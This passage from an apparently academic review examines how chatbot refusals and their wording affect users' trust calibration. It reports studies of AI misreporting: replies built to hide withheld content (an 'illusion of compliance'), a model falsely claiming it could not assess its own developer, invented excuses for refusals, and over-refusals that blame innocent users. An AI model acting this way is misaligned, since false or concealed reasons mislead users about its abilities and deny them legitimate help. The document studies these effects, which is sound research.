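In the multiple-choice part of the study, participants also gave their own answers. Wording that matched the model's confidence improved their calibration but didn't make these answers more accurate. They could see that an answer was doubtful but lacked the knowledge to replace it. A refusal leaves users in a similar position, except that they have no answer to rate. They can rate the remaining answers, as Nahar and colleagues' participants did, but those ratings don't cover the refused requests.

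### Which answers people accept

Measures of reliance use behaviour instead of stated beliefs. The two most direct ones are:

Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Measuring trust calibration requires researchers to know which answers are wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) prepared every answer in advance and presented it as the work of a fictional model called Theta. Their 308 participants relied more on both right and wrong answers when an explanation came with them. If the researchers had only counted accepted answers, they would have seen that reliance increased, but not that part of the increase was reliance on wrong answers.

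A score that combines following right advice with overriding wrong advice can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). They had become more likely to follow advice in general, and the overall score rose because they followed more of the right advice.

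Suppose a user sends a chatbot 100 requests, with these results:

| What the chatbot did | Requests | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Answered wrongly | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Refused | 20 | – | – |

Overreliance is 12/20, or 60%, and underreliance is 6/60, or 10%. Neither formula includes the 20 refusals, so with the same 80 answers, neither figure would change if the chatbot had refused 200 requests or none.

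Refusals can still shift these figures indirectly, by changing which answers the user sees. Suppose the chatbot would have answered 8 of the 20 refused requests wrongly, with errors so obvious that the user would have rejected all 8 answers. Overreliance would have been 12/28, or 43%, without the refusals, but is 60% with them, although the user's judgement is the same. A researcher who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that refusals make people credulous.

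Wolczynski and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing the decisions on which their AI adviser would give no advice, and by keeping the quality of its advice constant. However, all of its advice was appropriate, so the study can show whether people reject good advice but cannot measure overreliance, because there was no wrong advice to accept.

Acceptance also says little about influence, because people often accept an answer that they had already reached themselves. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask for a decision before the advice and again after it. They count only the cases in which the advice contradicts the first decision and one of the two is right:

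Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice ÷ all cases where the user began wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals to follow wrong advice ÷ all cases where the user began right and the advice was wrong

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. In the example of 100 requests, suppose that all of them are yes-or-no questions, and that the user had already reached 40 of the chatbot's 60 right answers himself. He accepts all 40 and switches to the right answer in 14 of the other 20 cases, so his RAIR is 14/20, or 70%. His underreliance was only 10%, but he rejected 30% of the good advice he needed. Suppose too that he began with the right answer in 10 of the 20 cases where the chatbot was wrong, and kept it in 6 of them. His RSR is 60%, and he gave up a right answer for the chatbot's wrong one only 4 times. The other 8 wrong answers he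 accepted confirmed mistakes he had already made.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures with 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI system. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the advice. RAIR was 39% in that group and 30% in the other, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, while RSR hardly differed (69% and 72%). Average trust ratings were 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so the difference in behaviour would not have been visible from a questionnaire alone.

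*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Thirteen measured overreliance, ten measured relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine measured relative self-reliance (RSR). The review lists eight possible outcomes, based on whether the person's first decision, the system's advice and the person's final decision were right or wrong. None covers cases where the system withheld advice.

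### What people expect the system to do

A measure of the missing part has to ask about the refused requests themselves. Suppose that in the example the chatbot could have answered 12 of the 20 refused requests correctly, and the user believes that it could have answered 3. A simple measure of his error is:

Capability error = (requests he thinks it could have answered − requests it could have answered) ÷ all refused requests

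This comes to (3 − 12)/20, or −45 percentage points, where the minus sign marks an underestimate. The same user accepted 60% of the chatbot's wrong answers. He relies too much on the answers it gives and underestimates what else it could have told him. A single trust score might average these errors into a value that looks reasonable.

The capability error has the same weakness as a calibration score because it compares totals. If the 3 requests he thinks the system can handle are among the 12 it can actually handle, he is wrong about 9 of the 20. If they are among the other 8, he is wrong about 15. The capability error is −45 points in both cases, so researchers need his judgement on each request to tell the cases apart.

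They also need to separate ability from willingness. Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly. For a system that sometimes refuses, that probability combines two beliefs:

P(right answer) = P(it answers) × P(the answer is right, if it answers)

A user who estimates a 45% chance of getting a correct answer may expect the system to refuse half the time and to be right in 90% of the answers it gives. Another user with the same estimate may expect an answer 90% of the time but think half of those answers will be wrong. The first user should reword the request or go elsewhere, while the second should check whatever comes back. Researchers could tell these users apart by asking separately, before the response appears, how likely the system is to answer and how likely any answer is to be correct.

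Such expectations have practical effects. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which game players who judged an AI agent's abilities more accurately won more often. But a correct prediction doesn't prove that the person understands the system. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose mental models fully matched an algorithm's goal predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, but 8% of participants got at least 80% right with a model that matched poorly or not at all. A user might likewise predict every refusal of medical questions while believing that the chatbot knows no medicine, when in fact a rule stops it from answering. To detect this mistake, researchers have to ask for the reason too, or test a case where the two explanations predict different results, such as a medical question that no rule covers.

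Finding out what the system could have done is harder than asking users what they believe. In an experiment, researchers can prepare and check an answer to every request, then withhold some of the answers. With a commercial chatbot, they would need the developer to switch off the rule or filter behind the refusal, since rewording a request changes the task as well as the reply. They also can't assume that an answer withheld because the system was unsure would have been wrong. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' own confidence separates right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. A model would have to discard more than half of its right answers to cut errors from 25% to 5% by declining when unsure.

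### Why logs and satisfaction scores are not enough

Companies have records of what millions of people do after a refusal, such as rewording the request, leaving or coming back another day. But *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that chat logs document what users say next and leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. A user who gives up after a policy refusal may have understood the rule, or may have decided that the chatbot is incompetent. One who returns the next day may do so out of trust, habit or the lack of an alternative.

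Satisfaction and preference scores are also common, but they can rise while calibration gets worse. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people thought answers with explanations were better justified and felt more confident in their own final answers, but the explanations also made them accept more wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. They suggest that training on human preferences may contribute to the problem, because it teaches models to produce the longer, more detailed explanations that people tend to prefer.

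When a chatbot honestly admits that it doesn't know something, the user's calibration may improve even if she gives the reply a low rating. If a preference test asks her to choose between two replies straight after the exchange, she may well pick a confident but made-up answer. A more useful measure is how the exchange changes her estimate of what the chatbot knows, which neither a thumbs-down nor a preference choice records.

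### An experiment that would measure calibration

A better experiment would start with a fixed set of answers whose accuracy the researchers know, as Kim and colleagues' did. It would include answers to requests the system will refuse, so that the researchers can score participants' beliefs about those too. Participants would decide first, see the chatbot's reply and then decide again. The researchers could then measure RAIR and RSR as well as overreliance and underreliance.

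If one group of participants gets 80 answers and 20 refusals while another gets 100 answers, the second group has seen more of the system's work, and that could explain any difference in trust. A fairer comparison would show both groups the same 80 answers. For the other 20 tasks, one group would get refusals, and the researchers would tell the other group beforehand that it has to do those tasks without help.

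The researchers should also control when refusals occur. Someone who gets three refusals in the first five requests has much less other evidence about the chatbot than someone who gets them after 50 good answers. A refusal may also look like caution just after an obvious mistake, but like a rule after a run of correct answers. Randomising the position of refusals would stop these differences from favouring one group, and comparing early with late refusals would show how much timing matters.

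Participants also need something to lose, since trust in Lee and See's sense involves vulnerability. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision, which gives people a reason to try, but a mistake forfeits only those 12 cents. Experimenters could deduct money for accepting a wrong answer and charge a small fee for checking one, so that overreliance and needless checking both cost participants money. They should also recruit some people who know the subject. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and a layperson who can't judge a legal answer can do little except accept it or guess.

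The most important measurements come after the refusals, perhaps several days later. Both groups would use the same chatbot for new tasks, some close to the refused subject and some far from it, and it would now answer everything, giving everyone the same answers. Before each task, participants would estimate whether the chatbot will answer and whether the answer will be right. They would then choose whether to use it, because measuring only whether people accept or reject answers would miss those who have given up on the chatbot. The researchers should not reveal which answers were correct until this stage is over, because that feedback could erase the effect of the refusals.

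Such a study could compare groups much more reliably than it could assess individuals. With only 20 wrong answers from the system, one person's overreliance of 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. RSR is noisier still because it uses only the system's wrong answers to questions the person first got right. Schemmer and colleagues gave each participant wrong advice on 8 reviews, and people judged about 55% of reviews correctly on their own, which leaves four or five usable cases per person.

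## Experiments on how a refusal is worded and explained

In most published experiments on the wording of refusals, researchers use a simpler design than the one just described. They show people a refusal and ask them to rate it.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two early studies of how refusals are worded. One dealt with requests that a language model lacks the technical ability to fulfil, the other with requests that it declines because of social policy. The studies compared a brief refusal that gave no reason with factual, diverting and opinionated refusals. Participants found the brief refusal more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the others. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which steers the user towards something else.

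These ratings measure only users' perceptions. A refusal that redirects the user to something else can be pleasant without revealing whether the system was unable to answer or not allowed to. A user who is happy with the substitute may never find out.

### Partial compliance and how people rate it

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a larger study with 480 participants in the United States. They first wrote 45 neutral-sounding requests and paired each with a harmless and a malicious motive. For example, a notary or an identity thief could ask which documents prove someone's identity. They kept a pair only if at least five of six human judges agreed on the motives.

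The user study used 20 of these requests. Each participant played the part of someone with a given motive, read eight replies that GPT-4o had written in advance, and rated each one straight away, which produced 3,840 ratings of request and reply. Four of the eight replies were full answers. The other four were a direct refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a related topic, and partial compliance. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, follow from the regression results that Zheng and colleagues report:

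| Reply | Helpful | Transparent | Would use again | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.35 | 5.49 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.41 | 4.28 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.30 | 4.25 | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 3.58 | 3.24 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 5.15 |

A direct refusal scored 3.68 points lower on helpfulness than a full answer, and partial compliance scored 1.42 points lower. Partial compliance also lowered the other ratings in the table by less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Adding a reason to a refusal mainly raised its transparency rating (by 1.5 points), with a smaller gain in helpfulness (0.6 points).

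The success of partial compliance is a problem for calibration because of how Zheng and colleagues defined it. They told GPT-4o to write replies that seem cooperative but are deliberately vague or incomplete, and not to mention that anything was missing. They call the effect an "illusion of compliance". The intervention was therefore hidden, unlike in partial compliance that discloses what is left out. Participants still rated these replies about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason. They rated the replies only 1.34 points less compliant than full answers, compared with 4.18 points less for direct refusals.

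One of the requests was "How do vaccines work?" A user who gets a vague reply, with no sign that the chatbot is leaving anything out, has good reason to think it knows little about vaccines. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought the chatbot could have said, so their study also measured only perception. A useful follow-up would add a sentence to the same vague replies saying that they leave out some detail, then ask people how much the chatbot knows. If satisfaction fell while their estimates became more accurate, the ratings in the table would be a poor guide to good design.

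Zheng and colleagues also found that the best predictor of every rating was how well the reply matched what participants expected, while the motive participants were assigned hardly mattered. Both findings need caution because participants rated the match and their satisfaction on the same form, moments apart. People who dislike a reply may mark it down on every question.

The design cannot establish the researchers' further conclusion that people react worse to refusals when their motive is malicious. Each participant got refusals either to all the harmless requests or to all the malicious ones, and full answers to the rest. The regression includes separate terms for the motive, the type of reply, and whether the system treated the request correctly, but the first two determine the third. Because of this complete overlap, the individual coefficients have no unique values. Their sums do have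 unique values, and these differ little between motives. Relative to a full answer to a harmless request, a direct refusal scored 4.05 points lower on helpfulness if the request was harmless and 3.93 points lower if it was malicious.

### What models do and what training rewards

Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, on their 45 requests and on 440 others that sound harmful but are innocent in context. The models used partial compliance less than other kinds of refusal. The GPT-4 models gave the most direct refusals, while Claude tended to redirect. Most models answered more of the neutral requests when told that the user's motive was harmless.

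The researchers then tested six reward models, which score candidate replies so that developers can train a chatbot to produce the higher-scoring ones. One of the six was GPT-4o acting as a judge. The models often scored partial compliance lowest among the kinds of refusal, and several gave direct refusals the top score when the motive was malicious. Their rankings also differed, with two models ranking full answers first on the requests that sound harmful, whatever the motive.

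Zheng and colleagues see a mismatch between what training rewards and what users want, and they recommend more partial compliance. It is less obvious that the reward models are wrong for trust calibration, because penalizing vague replies also discourages replies that conceal that information is being withheld.

Developers can keep most of the benefit without the concealment. Li and colleagues point to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan et al., 2025), which argues for replies that meet the user's underlying need without the harmful details. A safe completion can openly mark where it stops, so that users know the gap is deliberate. Without that marking, it has the same problem as the vague replies in Zheng and colleagues' study.

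### What a refusal contains besides "no"

Real refusals usually contain many more elements than the experiments varied. Li and colleagues based their taxonomy on research into how people turn down requests, which treats a refusal as a threat to the other person's self-image. People soften the threat with apologies, hedges and explanations, or make it worse with criticism. The taxonomy classifies responses first by whether the model did the task, then by the reason it gave for not doing it, and finally by features such as an apology, blame or an alternative.

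The table shows how often five of the 16 models used some of these features when they refused harmful requests.

| Share of refusals that | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give no reason | 92% | 9% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Call the request wrong | 4% | 61% | 82% | 91% | 78% |
| Apologise | 94% | 4% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| Offer other help | 4% | 85% | 71% | 13% | 56% |
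| Supply an alternative in the reply | 7% | 39% | 44% | 67% | 33% |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the five, typically apologised and refused without adding anything else. The newer models rarely apologised but usually told users that the request was wrong. Across all 16 models, 55% of refusals offered some other help and 39% supplied it. Li and colleagues labelled the replies using GPT-5.5, which agreed less well with human judges on whether a reply supplied an alternative than on whether it offered one, so the last row is more approximate than the others.

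None of the 16 models ever hedged a refusal, for instance by saying it might not be able to help. A user therefore can't tell from the tone whether a request was clearly not allowed or a borderline case that the model might accept with more information.

The older style of short, unexplained refusal was partly deliberate. *SpecEval* (2025), a test of whether models follow their developers' guidelines, quotes an OpenAI instruction that refusals should usually be one sentence, made up of an apology and "a brief statement of inability to comply with the request", and should never be preachy. In one test case, a user asks for a message that poses as a recruiter to deceive a named employee. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2 explained what was wrong with the idea, while GPT-4.1 replied only that it couldn't assist. *SpecEval* counted only GPT-4.1's reply as meeting the guideline, although it gave the user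 no reason for the refusal.

Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to open apologetically and then moralise.

Blaming the user does give them some information about why the chatbot refused. If it says a request is unethical, the user can infer that it is unwilling to help, and has less reason to suspect that it lacks a tool or the knowledge. In an over-refusal, however, the chatbot accuses someone who has done nothing wrong and gives a false reason for refusing.

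Reasons may also affect how often models over-refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on only a refusal's statement that the model won't help, only its rationale, or both. Models trained on rationales alone answered more of the harmless requests that look harmful.

### Whether the stated reason is true

A model generates its explanation for a refusal in the same way as the rest of its text, and the explanation may not describe the actual cause. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a model gave an ethical reason for not visiting a website when it was unable to visit it because it had no internet access.

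The reverse also seems to happen. In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) analysed a single 86-turn conversation. The model readily evaluated outside companies and fictional organisations. When the user asked it to evaluate its own provider or that provider's policies, it repeatedly replied that the function was not available, or that it couldn't judge without access to internal documents, which it had not needed to assess the other companies.

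Lee calls this pattern "learned incapacity" and suggests that training may have taught the model to avoid sensitive topics by claiming it can't handle them. Lee acknowledges that one conversation can't establish this. Some questions about a company's internal rules do require its documents. Still, a user who believed the excuse would underestimate the model's ability to analyse companies, and a plain "I'd rather not assess my own developer" would have avoided that mistake.

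When a model's stated reason is that something is missing, researchers can test that reason directly by supplying the missing thing and checking whether the model changes its decision. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, applied this test to rejected quiz answers, which are not refusals but raise the same problem. Small open models chose between several films or people based on short profiles. Rastogi then asked the models which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. A model might answer, for example, that it had ruled out a film because the profile did not mention the director's death.

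About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. Asking the models for a reason raised how often they gave one from 21% to 73% of cases, but the share of false complaints stayed the same. If refusals work similarly, asking a chatbot to explain a refusal will produce more explanations without making them more reliable.

When a complaint was accurate, Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile and asked the question again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. In the main comparison, which used three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the models were more likely to switch to that candidate after the missing fact was added than after the irrelevant sentence was (an odds ratio of 3.57, with a wide 95% interval of 1.54 to 8.26). This suggests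 the stated reason sometimes mattered. But the difference was not significant when the same models chose among six candidates instead of four, or when Rastogi repeated the test on three other models.

The clearest result was that, with six candidates, the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than when he added it to one the model hadn't mentioned. Editing the criticised profile had an effect regardless of the edit's content.

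Users who test a refusal by rewording their request may misread the result. Suppose a chatbot declines to find a dentist's phone number, saying it is private, then agrees once the user explains that the number belongs to the practice. The user will naturally conclude that privacy was the true reason, but without a control condition, they can't rule out that the chatbot would have agreed after any rewording.

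### Whether a false reason is worse than none

People seem to be poor at spotting false explanations when they see them one at a time. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters using an AI assistant to choose headlines. Some suggestions came with an ordinary explanation, and others with one the researchers had told the model to make up. When participants rated each suggestion separately, their trust did not differ significantly between the types of reply, and most ratings were high. When they ranked suggestions side by side, they placed those with false explanations lower. Users nearly always see a refusal on its own, so they have no truthful version to compare it with.

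Sharma and colleagues measured only stated trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) also recorded what people did, and they compared false explanations with none. Their 80 participants guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, saw the predictions of a supposed AI that was right half the time, and could then change their answers. Half of them also saw explanations that had nothing to do with the predictions, which the researchers produced by picking a line of the lyrics at random and telling ChatGPT to write a justification around it.

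The explanations made little difference. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched to its answer only 8% of the time on average. Seven people who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten who saw none. The group with explanations reported slightly more trust, but only 31 people filled in that questionnaire, and none of the differences in trust or switching was statistically significant. Some explanations referred to the singer's delivery, which the AI supposedly had no information about, and no participant pointed this out. Spillner and colleagues cite work by Eiband and colleagues on "placebic" explanations, which convey no information but can affect trust about as much as real ones. "I can't help because I'm unable to assist with this" would be a placebic explanation for a refusal.

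Spillner and colleagues' study comes closest to directly comparing a false reason with silence, but participants changed their answers so rarely that it could easily have missed a real effect. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, measured calibration more fully. They gave 125 high-school graduates science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them, along with an AI's answers. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for correctly judging which were right.

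| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

A one-sided argument made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while arguments on both sides seemed to help them tell the two apart. Each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily produce the 7-point difference in wrong answers accepted. Participants rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but a different model had written it afterwards, so their ratings are not evidence that they understood.

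None of these experiments gave people a false reason for a refusal and then measured what they believed about the system. Wester, Zheng, Sharma and their colleagues measured only perception. Spillner and colleagues also measured reliance, and Palod and colleagues measured calibration, but both studied answers rather than refusals. For now, the effect of a false reason for a refusal on people's beliefs about the system has to be inferred.

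Suppose half of a chatbot's refusals come from rules and half from inability, and the user knows this. If the chatbot gives no reason, she assigns each cause a probability of 0.5. A standard way to score her belief is the squared difference between the probability she gave a cause and the truth (1 if it was the cause, 0 if not). Here that is 0.25 whichever cause is the real one. Now suppose the chatbot gives a reason, and she believes it with a probability of 0.9. Her error is 0.01 if the reason is true and 0.81 if it is false. If a share t of the reasons are true, her average error is:

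0.01t + 0.81(1 − t)

This is greater than 0.25 when t is below 0.7, so if more than 30% of the reasons are false, she would have been better off with a chatbot that never explained itself. In general, for a user who believes stated reasons with probability b, the reasons must be true at least (b + 0.5)/2 of the time. A more sceptical user who believes them with probability 0.7 still benefits if more than 60% are true. A user who knew exactly how often the reasons were false, and discounted them accordingly, would on average never do worse than with silence.

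So a false reason that the user believes leaves their trust worse calibrated than no reason, because it replaces uncertainty with a confident mistake that is hard to notice. The overall effect of explaining refusals on calibration depends on how often the explanations are false, which researchers have not yet measured for refusals. Rastogi's figure of 32% would be just past the break-even point for the trusting user in the example, but it comes from small models comparing film profiles, which are a poor guide to what a large commercial chatbot does when it refuses.

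This is an argument against inventing an excuse when an operator's rule is confidential. The airline assistant that isn't allowed to discuss the weather would mislead customers more by claiming to have no weather data than by giving no reason.

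## Experiments on repeated refusals and trust in the answers that remain

People who regularly use a chatbot see refusals among its answers, and a refusal might change how much they believe the answers around it. Ratings of a single refusal can't measure this effect, so Nahar and colleagues mixed refusals with true and false answers and varied how many refusals people saw.

### Eighteen questions with no refusals, two or four

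The 599 participants, all US adults, clicked through 18 questions and saw a reply to each. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a general benchmark covering subjects such as health, law and finance. One example is whether American lawyers may lie for their clients. The researchers had used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance to write a true answer to each question, then a believable false one that changed an important fact. Participants did not know that some answers were deliberately false.

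One group received nine true answers and nine false ones. Two groups received two refusals, with eight true and eight false answers, and another two received four refusals, with seven of each. Every refusal said that the system couldn't answer the question. For one of the two groups at each number of refusals, it also gave a reason, which was either that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply and the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5. At the end they rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, reliability and usefulness.

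| Group | Satisfaction: true answers | Satisfaction: false answers | Satisfaction: refusals | Perceived accuracy: true answers | Perceived accuracy: false answers | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.98 | 3.06 | 3.35 |
| Two, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.86 | 3.06 | 3.30 |
| Two, with reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.89 | 3.05 | 3.32 |
| Four, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 3.92 | 3.11 | 3.21 |
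| Four, with reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 3.91 | 3.16 | 3.22 |

(The figures for the whole system are estimates for a participant with an average score on a personality measure that the researchers included.)

People were far more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal, even though they rated the false answers as clearly less accurate than the true ones. They seem to have valued a definite reply for its own sake. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on ratings like these may learn to guess when it ought to decline.

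Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when refusals were rare (two in 18 replies). When they were frequent (four in 18), satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't show why, but repetition may be part of the explanation. People who got four refusals read each of the two reasons twice, while those who got two read each once, and a repeated reason starts to resemble a stock phrase. Explained refusals still lowered average satisfaction over all 18 replies, from 3.38 with no refusals to 3.21 with two.

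Despite this dissatisfaction, the five groups did not differ significantly in how accurate they thought the answers were, whether true or false, or in how they rated the whole system. Participants also guessed how confident the AI was in each reply, and their guesses were about 46 percentage points lower for refusals than for answers. So they took a refusal as a sign that the AI was unsure about that one question. They did not conclude that a system that refused some questions answered only when it was highly confident, since they guessed no higher confidence for the answers such systems gave.

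### Whether people were right to ignore the refusals

The refusals in this experiment did not indicate whether the remaining answers were accurate, because the researchers rotated the refusals across the questions, and half of the remaining answers were true and half false in every group. The calibrated response was therefore to trust a refusing chatbot's answers as much as those of the chatbot that never refused. Trusting them more would have been overtrust, and trusting them less would have been undertrust, relative to that chatbot. Equal ratings do not show that participants trusted the answers to the right degree overall, since false answers scored slightly above the midpoint of the accuracy scale in every group.

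Participants may have given the calibrated response because they judged the refusals uninformative, or because they never connected them with the other answers. To distinguish these explanations, the experiment would have needed a group in which refusals replaced wrong answers. Such a group might see nine true answers, five false ones and four refusals, so that 64% of the answers were true instead of 50%. Unchanged ratings would then be a mistake, and would suggest that people overlook refusals even when they make the remaining answers more accurate.

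The large number of false answers may have made the chatbot seem less cautious. A participant who notices it saying that lawyers may bend the truth has little reason to think that it stays silent whenever it is unsure. Users of a chatbot that is usually right see fewer such errors, so if they come to believe that it is cautious, that belief might last longer.

The results rule out a large effect but not a small one, because each comparison between two groups' accuracy ratings has a margin of error of about 0.18 points. A participant who believed that all four refusals had replaced wrong answers would expect 64% of the remaining answers to be true. If ratings moved in proportion, and the participant had no other way to judge the answers, that belief would raise the rating by nearly 0.6 points. No rise that large appeared, but a rise of 0.05 or 0.1 points could easily have gone unnoticed.

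Three features of the design limit how far the result applies to unexplained refusals in everyday use. Every stated reason was epistemic, so the study provides no evidence about people who know or suspect that a rule is behind a refusal. The researchers also randomised the order of the replies, so the study can't show whether a refusal affects how people judge the next answer. Finally, they did not measure reliance. Participants never had to act on an answer, check it or choose another source, and they had not asked the questions themselves. Someone who needs a reply before a deadline might abandon a chatbot after four refusals in 18 questions while still believing its answers are as good as before.

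### People who dislike open questions

An average of zero can hide groups that react in opposite ways. Nahar and colleagues looked for such groups by measuring participants' need for cognitive closure, which is a wish for definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. Participants rated how well six statements described them, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

Need for closure changed how refusals affected ratings of the whole system, but not how much less people liked refusals than answers. Participants who scored one standard deviation above average on the trait rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. Those one standard deviation below average rated it 0.24 points lower, although that difference was not statistically significant. At all three levels of need for closure the researchers compared, participants liked refusals a little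 over 1.9 points less than answers.

High scorers were also worse at spotting false answers. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for low scorers. A company that cut refusals to please high scorers would send more false answers to the people less able to recognise them.

The trait did not significantly alter how accurate people thought a refusing system's answers were compared with those of the system that never refused. These results are therefore not evidence that refusals raise some people's trust in the remaining answers and lower other people's. Other differences between people, such as how much they know about the subject or whether they suspect a rule is behind the refusals, might matter more, but the analysis did not cover them.

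### Systems that withhold uncertain predictions

Before chatbots became common, researchers had built software that makes a suggestion when its confidence is high and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. They call this selective prediction, or abstaining. It resembles an epistemic refusal, though these systems usually have one narrow task.

In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) had 108 people decide whether short phrases came from a description of a laptop or of a jacket. Twenty of the phrases were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand". Fictional software suggested the right label for every clear phrase. For the ambiguous phrases, it gave one group right suggestions, another group wrong suggestions and a third group none. The third group had learned beforehand that the software could not always reach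 a decision.

| Software's suggestion for ambiguous phrases | People's accuracy on those phrases | Rated performance (1–7) | Rated trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 76% | 6.00 | 5.78 |
| None | 69% | 5.89 | 5.72 |
| Wrong | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

None of the differences in ratings was statistically significant. Papenmeier and colleagues take this as a sign that abstaining need not damage a system's credibility, and Nahar and colleagues cite it in support of their own result. But the bottom row weakens that reading, because software that was wrong about ten of the 30 phrases seemed just as trustworthy to participants as software that was right about all of them. Participants got no feedback, and they could hardly tell a wrong suggestion from a right one on an ambiguous phrase. Since ten errors made no significant difference to the ratings, ten abstentions can't be expected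 to make one either.

Their behaviour was far more sensitive. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by 27 percentage points compared with no suggestion, while right suggestions raised it by seven, a gain that was not statistically significant. Of the participants who saw wrong suggestions, 56% reported that the software had not affected their choices. In this task, withholding a doubtful suggestion protected people from overreliance they were often unaware of.

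An abstention can also change how people decide the question that the system leaves unanswered. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that, on a yes-or-no task in wildlife conservation, telling people that the AI had deferred to them, without revealing its prediction, made their judgements more accurate. Developers usually test selective prediction in simulations, and this result contradicts the simulations' assumption that people who learn that the AI has abstained will decide as if there were no AI.

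Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less welcome change among 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and chose treatments. The condition can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of them. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, a model scored how likely each disease was. One group saw all the scores, including wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong score and a few right ones with the message "the model defers to you".

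For diseases on which the model was likely to mislead them, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its scores. Withholding the scores recovered part of this loss. But it also made clinicians more likely to leave a disease untreated than they had been without AI, especially if they had never used AI in their clinical work.

A likely explanation is that some clinicians took the missing score as weak evidence that the disease was absent, although they had been warned against this. After the three cases without AI, and before seeing any of the model's scores, each had to tick a box acknowledging that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The layout may still have encouraged the inference, because a blank often appeared beside scores for the other two diseases. Fatigue or practice could also account for some of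 the change, because the cases without AI always came first.

A chatbot can create the same kind of gap when it answers only part of a question. If a user lists three symptoms and the chatbot explains two but declines to discuss the third, the user may conclude that the third is nothing to worry about. A questionnaire on trust in the chatbot would not measure this miscalibrated belief about the user's health.

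### Hedging instead of refusing

Instead of refusing, a system can also answer and state that the answer is uncertain. In an experiment that Nahar and colleagues cite, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. Some saw only plain answers, while others saw a hedge at the start of half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems..."). Everyone could also search the web.

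| What people saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 81% | 64% |
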